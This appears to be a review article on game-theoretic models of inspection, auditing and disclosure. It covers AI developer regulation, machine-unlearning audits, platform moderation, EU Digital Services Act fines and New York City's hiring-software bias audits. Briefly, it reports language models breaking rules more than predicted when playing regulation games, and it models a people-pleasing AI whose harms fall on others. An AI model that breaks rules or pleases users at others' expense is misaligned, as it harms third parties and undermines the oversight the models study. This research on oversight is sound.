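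Unpredictable disclosure can do better. When an auditor has a poor reputation, the regulator should look for proof that it is the strategic type. Suppose this search would expose a strategic auditor with probability one half within a year. If an auditor starts with an *R* of 0.2 and is not exposed, its *R* rises to one third, which may be high enough to make effort worthwhile. When the reputation is fairly good, the regulator should look for proof that the auditor is the committed type. If none appears, the auditor's reputation rises more slowly, so the auditor spends longer in the range where it makes an effort. Auditors with the best reputations should face no disclosure at all, as a reward for reaching that level. The published version of the paper adds that noisy information can also help.

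This is compatible with publishing what auditors find at firms. The harmful disclosure in the model reveals the auditor's type, a fixed fact about its competence, whereas audit results describe the firm. Publishing those results can even strengthen the auditor's incentives, because outsiders can then compare a clean audit with what happened later, and a strategic auditor works because it fears that comparison. A public list of an auditor's past mistakes has the same effect as the scandals in the model.

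The assumption that an auditor's type is fixed is also the model's main weakness as a guide to policy. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. Marinovic and Szydlowski treat this as a fixed delay, which performs badly in their model. But the rule is meant to make audit firms improve, and auditors in the model cannot change their type.

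The model also has only one auditor. Exposing a bad auditor is more useful if clients can switch to a better one. Marinovic and Szydlowski cite studies showing that audit firms are more likely to lose clients and market share when inspectors find deficiencies. A specialised field with very few qualified auditors would be closer to the model.

Since early 2017, audit reports in the United States have had to name the partner in charge. According to *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2022), this gives partners more reason to protect their own reputations but less reason to check each other's work. When only the firm's name was public, one partner's failure hurt every partner's reputation. Audit quality could therefore fall even though each partner is more accountable.

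### Publishing the leanings of a panel

A similar question arises about how much to publish on each member of an expert panel. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a regulator who asks several named experts whether something is safe. Each expert has a leaning, for example from a financial tie to the manufacturer, that makes one answer easier to give. Each also wants a reputation for ability. The experts submit sealed answers, and the truth eventually comes out. An auditor who has verified the leanings can keep them secret, publish each expert's leaning by name, or publish only how many experts lean each way.

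Disclosing an expert's industry tie has an unexpected disadvantage. If the expert wrongly says that a product is safe, the public blames the tie and thinks only slightly worse of the expert's ability. The expert therefore has less to gain from following evidence that the product is unsafe.

The table shows the reputational reward for following such evidence when hardly anyone does so, relative to the reward under secrecy.

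| Number of experts | Leanings secret | Only the count published | Leanings published by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.25 |

With a very large panel, disclosing only the number of experts who have a conflict gives a reward of 1.25, five times the reward under naming. The public doesn't know which experts have the conflict, so it can't excuse any particular answer, and each surprising answer also changes its guesses about who leans which way. In a small panel, the number reveals too much. Disclosing it gives a higher reward than secrecy starting at ten experts, but there the difference is less than a tenth of a percent, so only much larger panels gain noticeably.

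Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for any given behaviour by the experts, publishing only a count of their leanings alongside their named answers reveals as much about safety as a full list of leanings. Suppose six of ten experts lean towards "safe" but eight give that answer. If experts rarely go against their leanings, and each one's evidence is right 70% of the time, the two extra answers multiply the odds of safety by about (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4, whichever two experts gave them.

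These rewards apply only to the first few experts who go against their leanings. If all the experts followed the evidence, the three policies would give the same reward. Lukyanov and Salakhov identify conditions under which publishing the count can sustain some honest dissent while secrecy and naming sustain none, at least among the simple strategies they consider. The experts' evidence must be right less than about 72% of the time on average, the auditor must release the count only after the experts have submitted their answers, and outsiders must not be able to guess the leanings from public affiliations. Even under these conditions, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone follows their leaning.

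When a panel has only one certifier, publishing the count is the same as publishing the certifier's name. Disclosing the certifier's financial ties helps buyers decide how much to trust a favourable certificate, but it also gives the certifier an excuse if the certificate proves wrong. The Gujarat reform avoided this trade-off by cutting the financial tie between the auditor and the plant.

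## What do the games written for AI regulation predict?

The models discussed so far could apply to paper mills or restaurants as well as to AI companies. Researchers have also written games specifically about AI developers, their users and the people who check them.

Most of these games use *evolutionary game theory*, in which players imitate each other, so they don't have to be fully rational or predict what others will do. Each group, such as developers or users, starts with a mix of strategies. Now and then a player compares its payoff with that of a random member of its group, and tends to copy that member's strategy if it earned more. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. A strategy spreads while it earns more than the alternative, and an outcome is stable if the few players who try something else do worse. The outcome can depend on the starting mix.

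### Users who trust only a working regulator

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model users, firms and regulators. A user decides whether to adopt an AI product, the firm whether to make it safe, and the regulator, acting as the inspector, whether to enforce the safety rules. In the paper's main examples, skipping safety saves the firm 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe firm 1.5. The regulator receives 4 whenever a user adopts the product, as if funded by a sales tax.

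In the basic version, regulators collect that money whether or not they enforce the rules. Regulators that don't enforce them do better because they save the cost, and others copy them. Enforcement dies out and firms skip safety, no matter how large the fine is.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe firms. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of imposing a fine by 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5, and all users adopt. Firms do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce (0.5 / 1.5), and regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of firms are unsafe. This is the inspection game again, except that players copy one another instead of calculating their best move. Enforcement and violations rise and fall in cycles, and on average a third of firms are unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues also list as stable an outcome in which every user trusts, every firm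 is safe and no regulator enforces. Under their equations it is unstable, because a firm could save 0.5 by skipping safety without risking a fine.

The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses its income of 4, even when every firm is safe and there is nobody to catch. If a share *x* of users behave this way and the rest never adopt, enforcement pays when 4*x* is more than it costs. (This assumes that rewards for catching firms only cover the cost of fining them.)

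| Cost of enforcement | Share of users who must follow the regulator's record |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 12.5% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3.5 | More than 87.5% |
| 5 | Even 100% is not enough |

If all users follow the record, safe development takes over when the cost of enforcement falls below 4. At a cost of 3.9, enforcing regulators earn slightly more than lax ones, so enforcement spreads. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, safe firms earn more than unsafe ones. At a cost of 4.1, enforcement disappears and users stop adopting AI.

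The initial share of safe firms matters too, because regulators in this model fine unsafe firms but don't keep their products off the market. If an unsafe product harms users as much as a safe one helps them, users benefit from basing their trust on the regulator's record only when more than half of firms are already safe. When enforcement is too expensive, conditional trust can make matters worse, because users then refuse even those unsafe products that would have done them some good.

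Alalawi and colleagues assume that users always recognise a lax regulator. If users sometimes miss one, it keeps part of its income. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, users have to recognise a lax regulator at least one time in eight for the remedy to work, which seems achievable. With a cost of 3, they have to recognise it three times in four. The regulator's income also has to depend on adoption, because an agency with a fixed budget loses nothing when users don't adopt AI.

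Users in this model decide only once. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead has them deal with AI companies repeatedly, and trusting a company means monitoring it less. Companies may then be able to shift more and more risk onto their users, a danger that the one-time model leaves out.

### Journalists in place of regulators

Most users would have to learn about a regulator's record from somebody else. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a group of commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against each product. A commentator who investigates is always right, while one who doesn't is wrong with some probability *w*. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. If users listen to them, investigating pays when

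*w* × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong) > cost of investigating.

In one of the paper's examples, *w* is 0.5 and the gain and loss are both 1, so commentators investigate if investigating costs less than 1. If it costs 5, the gain from being right would have to exceed 9 for them to investigate.

When commentators investigate firms, an unsafe firm sells nothing. It loses 4 in sales to save 0.5 on safety, so firms choose safety even without a regulator's enforcement. When commentators investigate regulators, they supply the information that Alalawi and colleagues assumed was available. The fine must still exceed the saving from skipping safety, and enforcement must also cost less than the regulator's income from adoption. Investigating firms therefore works in more situations, including those where enforcement is too expensive.

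This result depends on commentators judging products accurately. If they guess and are wrong half the time, a firm with no regulator earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 from a safe product and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from an unsafe one. Firms choose safety only if *w*, the commentators' error rate, is below about 44%. The model also assumes that every product has a commentator, while real journalists cover few of them. In the facial recognition audits described earlier, the companies that nobody had named still had high error rates.

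Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, study a similar idea, with the media in place of a formal regulator. Media coverage can lead firms to make safe products, but not if the information is too unreliable, or if following the media or making products safe costs too much.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game, with copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large in the four roles. Each copy chose once, without communicating with the others. In a follow-up, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play users, developers and regulators. The models trusted less and broke rules more than the theory predicts. Letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation, the remedy that works in theory, sometimes weakened cooperation. The results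 also varied with the language model.

These differences are hard to interpret. Evolutionary theory predicts where a population settles after its members have copied one another for a long time, and a single round gives players no chance to copy anyone. A language model's choices may also reflect how its training data describes regulators and technology companies, not only the payoffs in the prompt.

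### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that wants private auditors to invest in better tests but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Fifty AI companies race to release a new capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. In the paper's main example, each of two racing companies earns an average of 49 if both are careful and 30 if neither is. Without good auditors, the companies end up careless anyway, because a careful company usually loses the race to a careless one.

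A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and forces it to slow down, which is enough to make safety the better choice whatever the other company does. A low-quality auditor catches nobody. High-quality auditing costs the auditor 1 more per company than low-quality auditing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave, so they act safely with a high-quality auditor and unsafely with a low-quality one. The table shows what an auditor earns under three payment schemes when the payment is 1.2 per company.

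| Payment scheme | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subsidy for everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment for everyone, taken back if the auditor missed a violation | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat subsidy pays both kinds of auditor equally, so neither has a reason to improve. A bounty fails at any size because a good auditor never meets an unsafe company and so never collects it. A larger reward for detection did reduce violations in the ordinary inspection game, but there the firm had to choose without knowing whether the inspector would audit. Only the last scheme, which Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, pays a good auditor more than a bad one. It works when the payment is greater than 1, the extra cost of quality. If low-quality auditors caught half of unsafe companies and still failed to deter them, the payment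 would have to exceed 1 / (1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33.

Vigilant incentives require the government to discover violations the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues assume it always does, by monitoring AI incidents. If it discovered only one miss in five, a bad auditor would usually keep the money, and the payment would have to exceed 5. A government that could discover every miss would already be doing much of the auditor's work, although it may be easier to investigate an accident than to prevent one.

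Even with vigilant incentives, some auditors in the simulations remain low-quality. If companies become safe whatever their auditor does, low-quality auditors have no unsafe companies to miss, so they keep their payment. High-quality auditors then copy them, and unsafe companies eventually return. The simulated auditors also respond weakly to differences in earnings. At the paper's settings, an auditor that compares itself with one earning 0.2 more copies it 50.1% of the time, barely more often than if they earned the same.

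Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this imperfection. When risks are low and speed is valuable, society may prefer companies to hurry, and a government inspector that always tests thoroughly would slow them down. Private auditors stop investing where their tests deter nobody, so they cause less overregulation. This advantage shrinks if an AI disaster would hurt people outside the company, and Bova and colleagues find that overregulation is no longer an important concern when such harms are large enough.

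### How audits and rules can reduce compliance

When a company has to delete someone's data, erasing the stored copy isn't enough if the company has already trained a model on that data. *Machine unlearning* methods reduce the data's influence on the model, but usually make it less accurate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a firm chooses how thoroughly to unlearn the data and an auditor chooses how many tests to run.

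Let *ε* measure how much of the deleted data's influence may remain in the model, with zero meaning complete removal. If the auditor runs *n* independent tests, it detects a violation with probability 1 − e^(−*nε*), so weaker deletion is easier to detect. The auditor's payoff rises with revenue from fines and with more thorough deletion, and falls with the cost of testing.

Suppose the fine is 20, each test costs 1, and the firm has to delete 5% of its training data. With the paper's other values, Lin and colleagues' equations give these results:

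| | Tests on average | Remaining influence (*ε*) | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor keeps the number of tests secret | 7.4 | 0.14 | 64% |
| The auditor announces it in advance | 4.6 | 0.17 | 53% |

An auditor that keeps the number of tests secret can't influence the firm's choice, so it adds tests as long as they bring in more in fines than they cost. The firm expects this and deletes more thoroughly. If the auditor announces the number, it can commit to fewer tests. The firm then deletes less thoroughly, which leaves more for each test to find. The auditor's payoff rises by about 9%, and in Lin and colleagues' simulations the firm gains too. They call this a win-win outcome, although the people who asked for deletion get a less thorough one.

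Lin and colleagues prove that disclosure always increases the auditor's payoff, which makes sense because the auditor could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret. The effect on compliance depends on what the auditor wants. Disclosure weakens deletion only if the auditor cares enough about revenue. The result is therefore at least as much a reason to keep fine revenue away from auditors as it is an argument for disclosure.

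Oddly, a firm in the model that has to delete only 2% of its data deletes it more thoroughly than the auditor would order, yet still faces a 40% chance of a fine. This is because the tests check for any trace of the data, regardless of the level of deletion the auditor would order.

Regulation can also reduce safety by covering only part of the supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. The companies bargain over how to share the revenue. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second. A stronger standard that applies to both can increase safety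 and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share of the safety work. Disclosure plays no role in this result, because the model assumes that everyone knows the standard and that the penalties are strict enough to make the companies comply.

### Two genies

In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) leaves out regulators and asks whether users would choose a cautious AI system over a pleasing one. Villagers take their wishes to one of two genies. One says whatever will make the villager feel satisfied, and the harm it does falls on other villagers. The other audits each wish for harm and may refuse or modify it. Villagers tell each other how their wishes turned out and sometimes switch to the genie that seems better.

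The cautious genie looks worse at first, because the harm done by its competitor is scattered and few people have experience of the alternative. As more villagers use the cautious genie, others learn from their reports about both the harm and the alternative. Past a tipping point, the remaining villagers tend to switch too. In one of the paper's examples, the cautious genie is slightly less useful to the individual. If the typical villager in that example starts to believe the reports once 30% of the village uses the cautious genie, the tipping point is about 23% of the village. The village has to reach that point before it uses up its shared resources.

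The proof-checking program Lean has verified much of the mathematics. This includes the formula for which genie is more likely to take over, the conditions under which that formula favours the cautious one, and a limit on how hard the tipping point can be to reach. Lewis-Sandy lists three hypotheses that Lean takes as given:

- The cautious genie's advantage when many people use it makes up for its disadvantage when few do. For example, the advantage at 80% adoption must at least offset the disadvantage at 20%.
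- The difference in payoffs changes smoothly enough as adoption grows.
- A standard approximation for the waiting time holds. The verified results don't use it.

Lean cannot check whether the model describes real users. Lewis-Sandy assumes that people eventually notice when an AI system has failed them, that they tell each other, and that the community never forgets a harm. The first assumption is doubtful for the harms that matter most in AI, such as a biased decision that looks like an ordinary rejection.

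Wide adoption doesn't guarantee that the village benefits. Suppose the cautious genie checks carefully for dishonesty but gives greed little weight. It grants greedy wishes, its users are pleased, and the village becomes poorer while every audit shows an improvement. Lewis-Sandy finds that this happens only if the genie is much more useful to individuals than its competitor. Once everybody uses it, nothing in the model corrects the mistake, because nobody is left to report a better alternative.

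### Who has to notice?

| Model | What others can see | Who has to recognise bad conduct | Main condition for safe conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues | Each regulator's record | Users, who must spot lax regulators | Enforcement costs less than the income a lax regulator loses |
| Balabanova and colleagues, media investigate firms | Whether each product is safe | Commentators | Investigating pays, and sales are worth more than the cost of safety |
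| Balabanova and colleagues, media investigate regulators | Each regulator's record | Commentators | Investigating pays, enforcement pays, and the fine exceeds the saving from skipping safety |
| Bova and colleagues | The auditor's quality, which firms can see | The government, which must discover missed violations | The payment exceeds the extra cost of quality |
| Lin and colleagues | The number of tests, if the auditor announces it | The auditor | Announcing it improves deletion only if the auditor cares enough about deletion |
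| Lewis-Sandy | Users' experiences | Users, after the fact | Adoption passes the tipping point, and the genie's audit measures what the community values |

The models differ on whether revealing how good an auditor or regulator is supports or undermines auditing. The result depends on who has the information and whether they can penalize a bad auditor. When users can see a regulator's record, they stop adopting products from lax regulators' markets, and those regulators lose money. When only firms can see an auditor's quality, they take less care with bad auditors than with good ones, and a bounty then doesn't reward auditors for being good.

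Of the models in the table, only Lin and colleagues' has a parameter fitted to data. The parameter describes how much accuracy a machine-learning model loses through unlearning. They fitted it using a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images, and chose the fine, the cost of a test and the auditor's priorities by hand. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most in the other models, such as how often users recognise a lax regulator or how often a government learns what an auditor missed. The thresholds in this section show which quantities work against each other, but a government can't use them to calculate how much to pay an auditor or how large a fine to set.

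## Do the models fit platform moderation?

Online platforms inspect their users on a scale few public inspectors could match. *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024) cites Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when the company acted on 13.6 million pieces of terrorism-related content on Facebook and received 662,000 appeals. In the European Union, a regulator also inspects the largest platforms, and the models fit this inspection differently from the platforms' inspection of their users.

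### Two layers of inspection

| Assumption in the models | Platform inspects users | Regulator inspects platform |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are expensive, so the inspector rations them | Partly true. Software scans posts cheaply, but human reviewers are scarce. | Partly true. The law requires a yearly audit, but the regulator chooses which cases to investigate. |
| Others can see who broke the rules and what happened | Rarely true | True. The regulator announces its findings. |
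| A penalty hurts the violator | True only if the account is valuable | True, unless a court annuls the fine |
| The violator has a future to protect | True of established accounts, but not of throwaway ones | True |
| Everyone agrees on what a violation is | Often false | Often false, since the law asks for "reasonable" and "effective" measures |

The ease of opening a new account matters most in the first layer. In the inspection game, with a gain of 1 and a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of 4 made the deterrence threshold 22%. If a banned user can return freely, the penalty is zero and the threshold rises to 1 / 0.9, or 111%. Even checking every post would then not deter a spammer, because one post in ten gets through and the spammer loses nothing on the other nine. For a user whose account is worth 20 times the gain, the threshold is only 5.3%. The same moderation system can therefore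 deter established users but only remove spam after it is posted.

Platforms sometimes respond by hiding the penalty. *Shadowbanning* hides a user's posts from others without telling the user. According to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023), platform owners use it when they expect users to evade open suspensions and bans. It delays the user's return under a new name, but it cannot deter anyone if nobody notices it. It also gives users who broke a rule by mistake no chance to learn the rule.

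The platform may have little reason to audit, particularly when the violator is a paying advertiser. As in the inspection game, auditing is worthwhile only if the share of violators exceeds *c* / [*d*(*r* + ℓ)]. Suppose an audit costs 0.3 (*c*), removing a fraudulent advertisement costs the platform 0.5 in revenue (so *r* is −0.5), and leaving it up costs 0.6 in bad publicity (ℓ). Then *r* + ℓ is only 0.1, and auditing isn't worthwhile even if every advertisement is fraudulent. If a regulator adds an expected fine of 2 for each fraud the platform misses, auditing becomes worthwhile once more than 16% of advertisements are fraudulent.

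Fining the platform thus avoids Tsebelis's paradox, in which a higher penalty for violators only led the inspector to inspect less often. But the platform may remove too many posts, since the calculation includes no loss from deleting an honest user's post.

### Why readers may not believe a moderator

Moderation also affects readers, whom the inspection game leaves out. In Kominers and Shapiro's model, a post contains a claim about the world, such as that an official is corrupt, and a "key" that a reader may need to act on the claim, such as the official's home address. A reader who acts on a false claim loses 1 with the right key and 1 − γ without it, so γ measures how much the harm depends on the key.

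If readers know that the platform blocks only false claims, and trust it to do so, they can believe whatever gets through, and moderation never makes them worse off. But readers seldom know a platform's real policy, so Kominers and Shapiro ask which policies are safe regardless of what readers believe about the moderator.

When γ is 1, the platform can safely block the address. A suspicious reader may decide that the platform is protecting a corrupt official, but can't act on that suspicion without the address. When γ is 0, no policy that blocks anything is safe. If a platform blocks a false claim that genetically modified food is dangerous, a reader who thinks the platform serves agribusiness may take the block as confirmation. When γ is between 0 and 1, blocking the address can make a reader worse off by up to 1 − γ.

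This test is strict because a policy fails if it would harm a reader with any conceivable belief. A simpler example shows how much trust a platform needs. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and then sees that the platform has labelled it false. An honest platform labels all false claims and no others, while a biased one labels only true claims, to discredit them. If the reader thinks the platform has a 20% chance of being biased, the label lowers the reader's estimate that the claim is true to 10%. If the reader puts the chance of bias at 80%, the label raises that estimate to 63%. The label backfires once the reader thinks the platform is more likely biased than honest.

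Kominers and Shapiro have since replaced this paper with a more general one, *Robust Content Moderation* (2026), which allows the moderator to flag or secretly alter posts as well as block them. They show that a moderator can be sure of changing what readers do only by removing information. Erasing correct instructions for building a bomb works because no reader can reconstruct them, but if the moderator blocks instructions only when they match one particular recipe, a reader who knows the policy can work out the recipe from the block. Labelling a vaccine sceptic's post doesn't work reliably either. If the sceptic would say the same thing whatever the evidence, the post contains no information to remove, and a reader who distrusts the label can ignore it.

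Users can also disguise what they send, so erasing bomb instructions is enough only if the platform catches coded versions and the same instructions from other users. It may also have to remove useful content, such as a fertiliser recipe.

In their timeline of the major platforms' policies, some of the earliest and longest-lasting policies remove information, while some newer and shorter-lived ones do not. That fits the theory, but political pressure and cost could also explain why a platform drops a policy.

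Publishing the rules is not enough to earn readers' trust. When Twitter released part of its recommendation algorithm in 2023, it published 460,239 lines of code and withheld code that it said would help bad actors. Even with all of the code, readers would have to know that the platform applies it faithfully and trust the platform's judgment of what is true. An outside auditor could check whether the platform applies the code faithfully but would have more trouble checking its judgment.

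### What happened when eBay made honest ratings safer

Online markets provide some of the best evidence on how users respond to better information about each other. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) examines a change to eBay's rating system, through which buyers in effect audit sellers. Until May 2008, buyers and sellers rated each other publicly. A buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return, so many kept quiet. eBay then allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings or none.

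To measure the effect, the researchers needed ratings that this change did not directly alter. Since May 2007, buyers had also been able to give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published these only as averages, so sellers could not tell who had given a low score. Klein and colleagues collected monthly data on about 15,000 users from five product categories, and had star ratings for 5,224 sellers.

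| | Average stars before | Change after May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 4.71 | +0.058 |
| Sellers below the median | 4.59 | +0.090 |
| Sellers at or above the median | 4.81 | +0.032 |

Because most sellers have ratings close to 5, an increase of 0.058 stars is about the gap between the 40th and 60th percentiles of sellers before the change.

The improvement did not come from bad sellers leaving. About 1.2% of sellers became inactive each month before the change, and Klein and colleagues found no significant increase afterwards, even among sellers with below-median ratings. Sellers seem to have found it easier to improve than to leave. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% mentioned poor communication and 38% mentioned an item that never arrived, problems that sellers can often fix easily. In reputation models' terms, many of the worse sellers were strategic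 types rather than types committed to bad service.

eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so the study compares sellers with their own past and has no unaffected group. Buyers could also have become more generous with stars for some other reason. Against this, the number of star ratings per seller changed little, and their average had been flat before May 2008. How quickly sellers reacted is less certain. One estimate puts 71% of the improvement before October 2008, but another, which allows for time trends, puts the early effect at only 29% of the later one.

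The change raised *d*, the chance that bad service would appear on a seller's record, while the consequences of a bad record stayed the same. It worked on sellers who had a record to protect and had been eBay members for almost four years on average. This result does not show that better detection would deter someone who can easily open a new account.

### What the Digital Services Act makes public

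The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Burnat and Davidson, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, take steps to reduce them, report on content moderation every six months, give reasons for moderation decisions, and undergo an independent audit every year. The reasons go into a public database. Researchers who study systemic risks can request public data, and approved ones can request internal data too.

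Each platform hires and pays its own auditor, which raises the problem of capture. It must also publish the audit report. Only the European Commission can fine these platforms for failing in their special duties, so the Commission, rather than the auditor, corresponds to the inspector in the models.

Every large platform expects an audit every year, so a missing one would be a breach of the law rather than a sign that the auditor is short of staff. The known date also matters less than it did for air pollution, because the audit covers conduct over a long period rather than a single day. But a platform can still choose how to calculate the figures it reports. One of Burnat and Davidson's simulated firms prepares five estimates of the same figure, which vary randomly around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and reports the most favorable, overstating the figure by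 4.7 points on average. If each estimate rests on a defensible definition, an auditor might struggle to call the report false.

The public database has a similar weakness, because platforms describe their own decisions. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) audits what social media companies submitted to the database. Burnat and Davidson report that the audit found inconsistencies in how platforms report moderation but did not identify strategic intent. Two platforms may classify the same kind of decision differently because the categories are unclear, or because one of them wants to look better. Either way, a large number of reported removals could mean that a platform has many violations, strict moderation or a broad definition of removal.

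Outsiders could check these reports against posts they collect themselves, if platforms let them. Burnat and Davidson cite their own 2026 research on how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict the interfaces that software uses to collect data from their platforms. They say these restrictions create "audit blind-spots" for independent verification.

Most of the models treat *d* as a fixed property of the audit, but a platform that controls access to data can lower it. Suppose a platform that opened its data would face a 50% chance of a €550 million fine for another violation. If withholding the data removed that risk, it would save the platform €275 million on average, and a smaller penalty for refusing access would not give it enough reason to open the data. Regulators therefore need to base the penalty for withholding data on the violations the data might reveal.

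### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter). France 24's *The EU vows to pursue a €120 million fine on X* (2026) attributes the fine to breaches of transparency rules, notably over the blue "verification" checkmark that users could buy. The Commission also objected to X's advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The checkmark resembles a certificate that provides little information about its holder, although in this case the platform itself sold it.

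X has challenged the fine in court. In September 2026, the United States asked the court to let it intervene on X's side, and the EU said it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026).

The next two fines concerned illegal goods. The online marketplace Temu received a €200 million fine, and on July 20, 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, describes this as the largest DSA penalty up to then, imposed for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that it followed Temu's fine. The AliExpress fine punished conduct from before the Commission's decision, and possibly from before Temu's fine, so it doesn't show that Temu's fine failed to deter AliExpress.

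On October 26, 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's compliance plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised five measures, including a risk analysis specific to its platform and a review of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. Temu also promised to measure its progress with "reliable metrics", so the Commission will have to check the measurements as well as the results.

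Several other cases have reached only the stage of preliminary findings, which a company can contest before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine:

- **TikTok, February 6, 2026.** The Commission objected to addictive design, including endless scrolling. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".
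- **TikTok, July 24, 2026.** The second finding was that adults could view minors' accounts. As McNeil (2026), in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, reports, users aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public.
- **TikTok, November 2026.** The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations.
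- **Meta, December 3, 2026.** The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which it says users in the EU saw billions of times.

The Meta case connects the two layers of inspection because the Commission complains that Meta inspected its advertisers too little. It alleges, among other things, that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk and that it gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

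The Commission also says that Meta identified this risk in its first four yearly risk assessments, and that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. If so, four rounds of reporting gave the Commission a useful record but did not make Meta fix the problem. Independent auditors had to examine Meta's compliance during the same years. Comparing auditors' opinions with the Commission's final decisions, for Meta and other platforms, would give an estimate of how often the yearly audits detect serious violations. The estimate would be rough, because the Commission investigates only some platforms and may choose them partly based on the audits.

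### How large would a fine have to be?

With an audit every year, the audit probability *p* is 1, and deterrence depends on detection and the penalty. Detection here has to include every step to a fine that survives in court, which means an auditor or researcher must notice the violation, the Commission must pursue it, and judges must agree. A fined platform usually keeps what it earned from the violation in the meantime, so the fine has to exceed that gain divided by the chance of paying the fine.

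| Chance that a violation leads to a fine that stands | Fine needed for each €1 gained |
|---|---|
| 90% | €1.11 |
| 50% | €2 |
| 20% | €5 |
| 5% | €20 |

The longer enforcement takes, the more a platform gains from weak checks. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. If weak checks save a platform €100 million a year for four years before any fine, and the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine would have to exceed €800 million to deter the platform, and be larger still if the platform discounts the future. A fine the size of AliExpress's would deter this platform only if the chance of a fine were above 73%.

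The law allows much larger fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. With sales at that level, the cap would be about $11 billion, roughly 18 times the fine on AliExpress. The maximum could therefore deter even violations that the Commission seldom proves, but only if platforms expect fines much closer to the maximum than those the Commission has imposed so far.

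X's appeal therefore matters to other platforms. If the court upholds the fine, platforms can be more confident that later fines will stand. If it annuls the fine, the effect depends on the grounds. A procedural mistake is easy to correct in the next case, but a narrow reading of the law could protect the same conduct on every platform. American support for X may also lead US companies to expect milder treatment. The two larger fines went to marketplaces with Chinese parent companies, but three decisions are too few to show whether political pressure affects the amounts.

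## Do the models fit AI audits and certificates as they exist?

Europe's largest platforms must undergo an audit every year, but few AI companies have to. Outside scrutiny of AI comes from a city law on hiring software, a European law whose main assessment rules don't apply yet, voluntary certificates, and agreements that developers negotiate with evaluators. How well the models fit each arrangement depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what becomes public, how likely problems are to be detected, and what a firm loses when an audit goes badly.

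### Hiring software in New York City

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (N'dure), employers must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

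The employer or the tool's vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, usually by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

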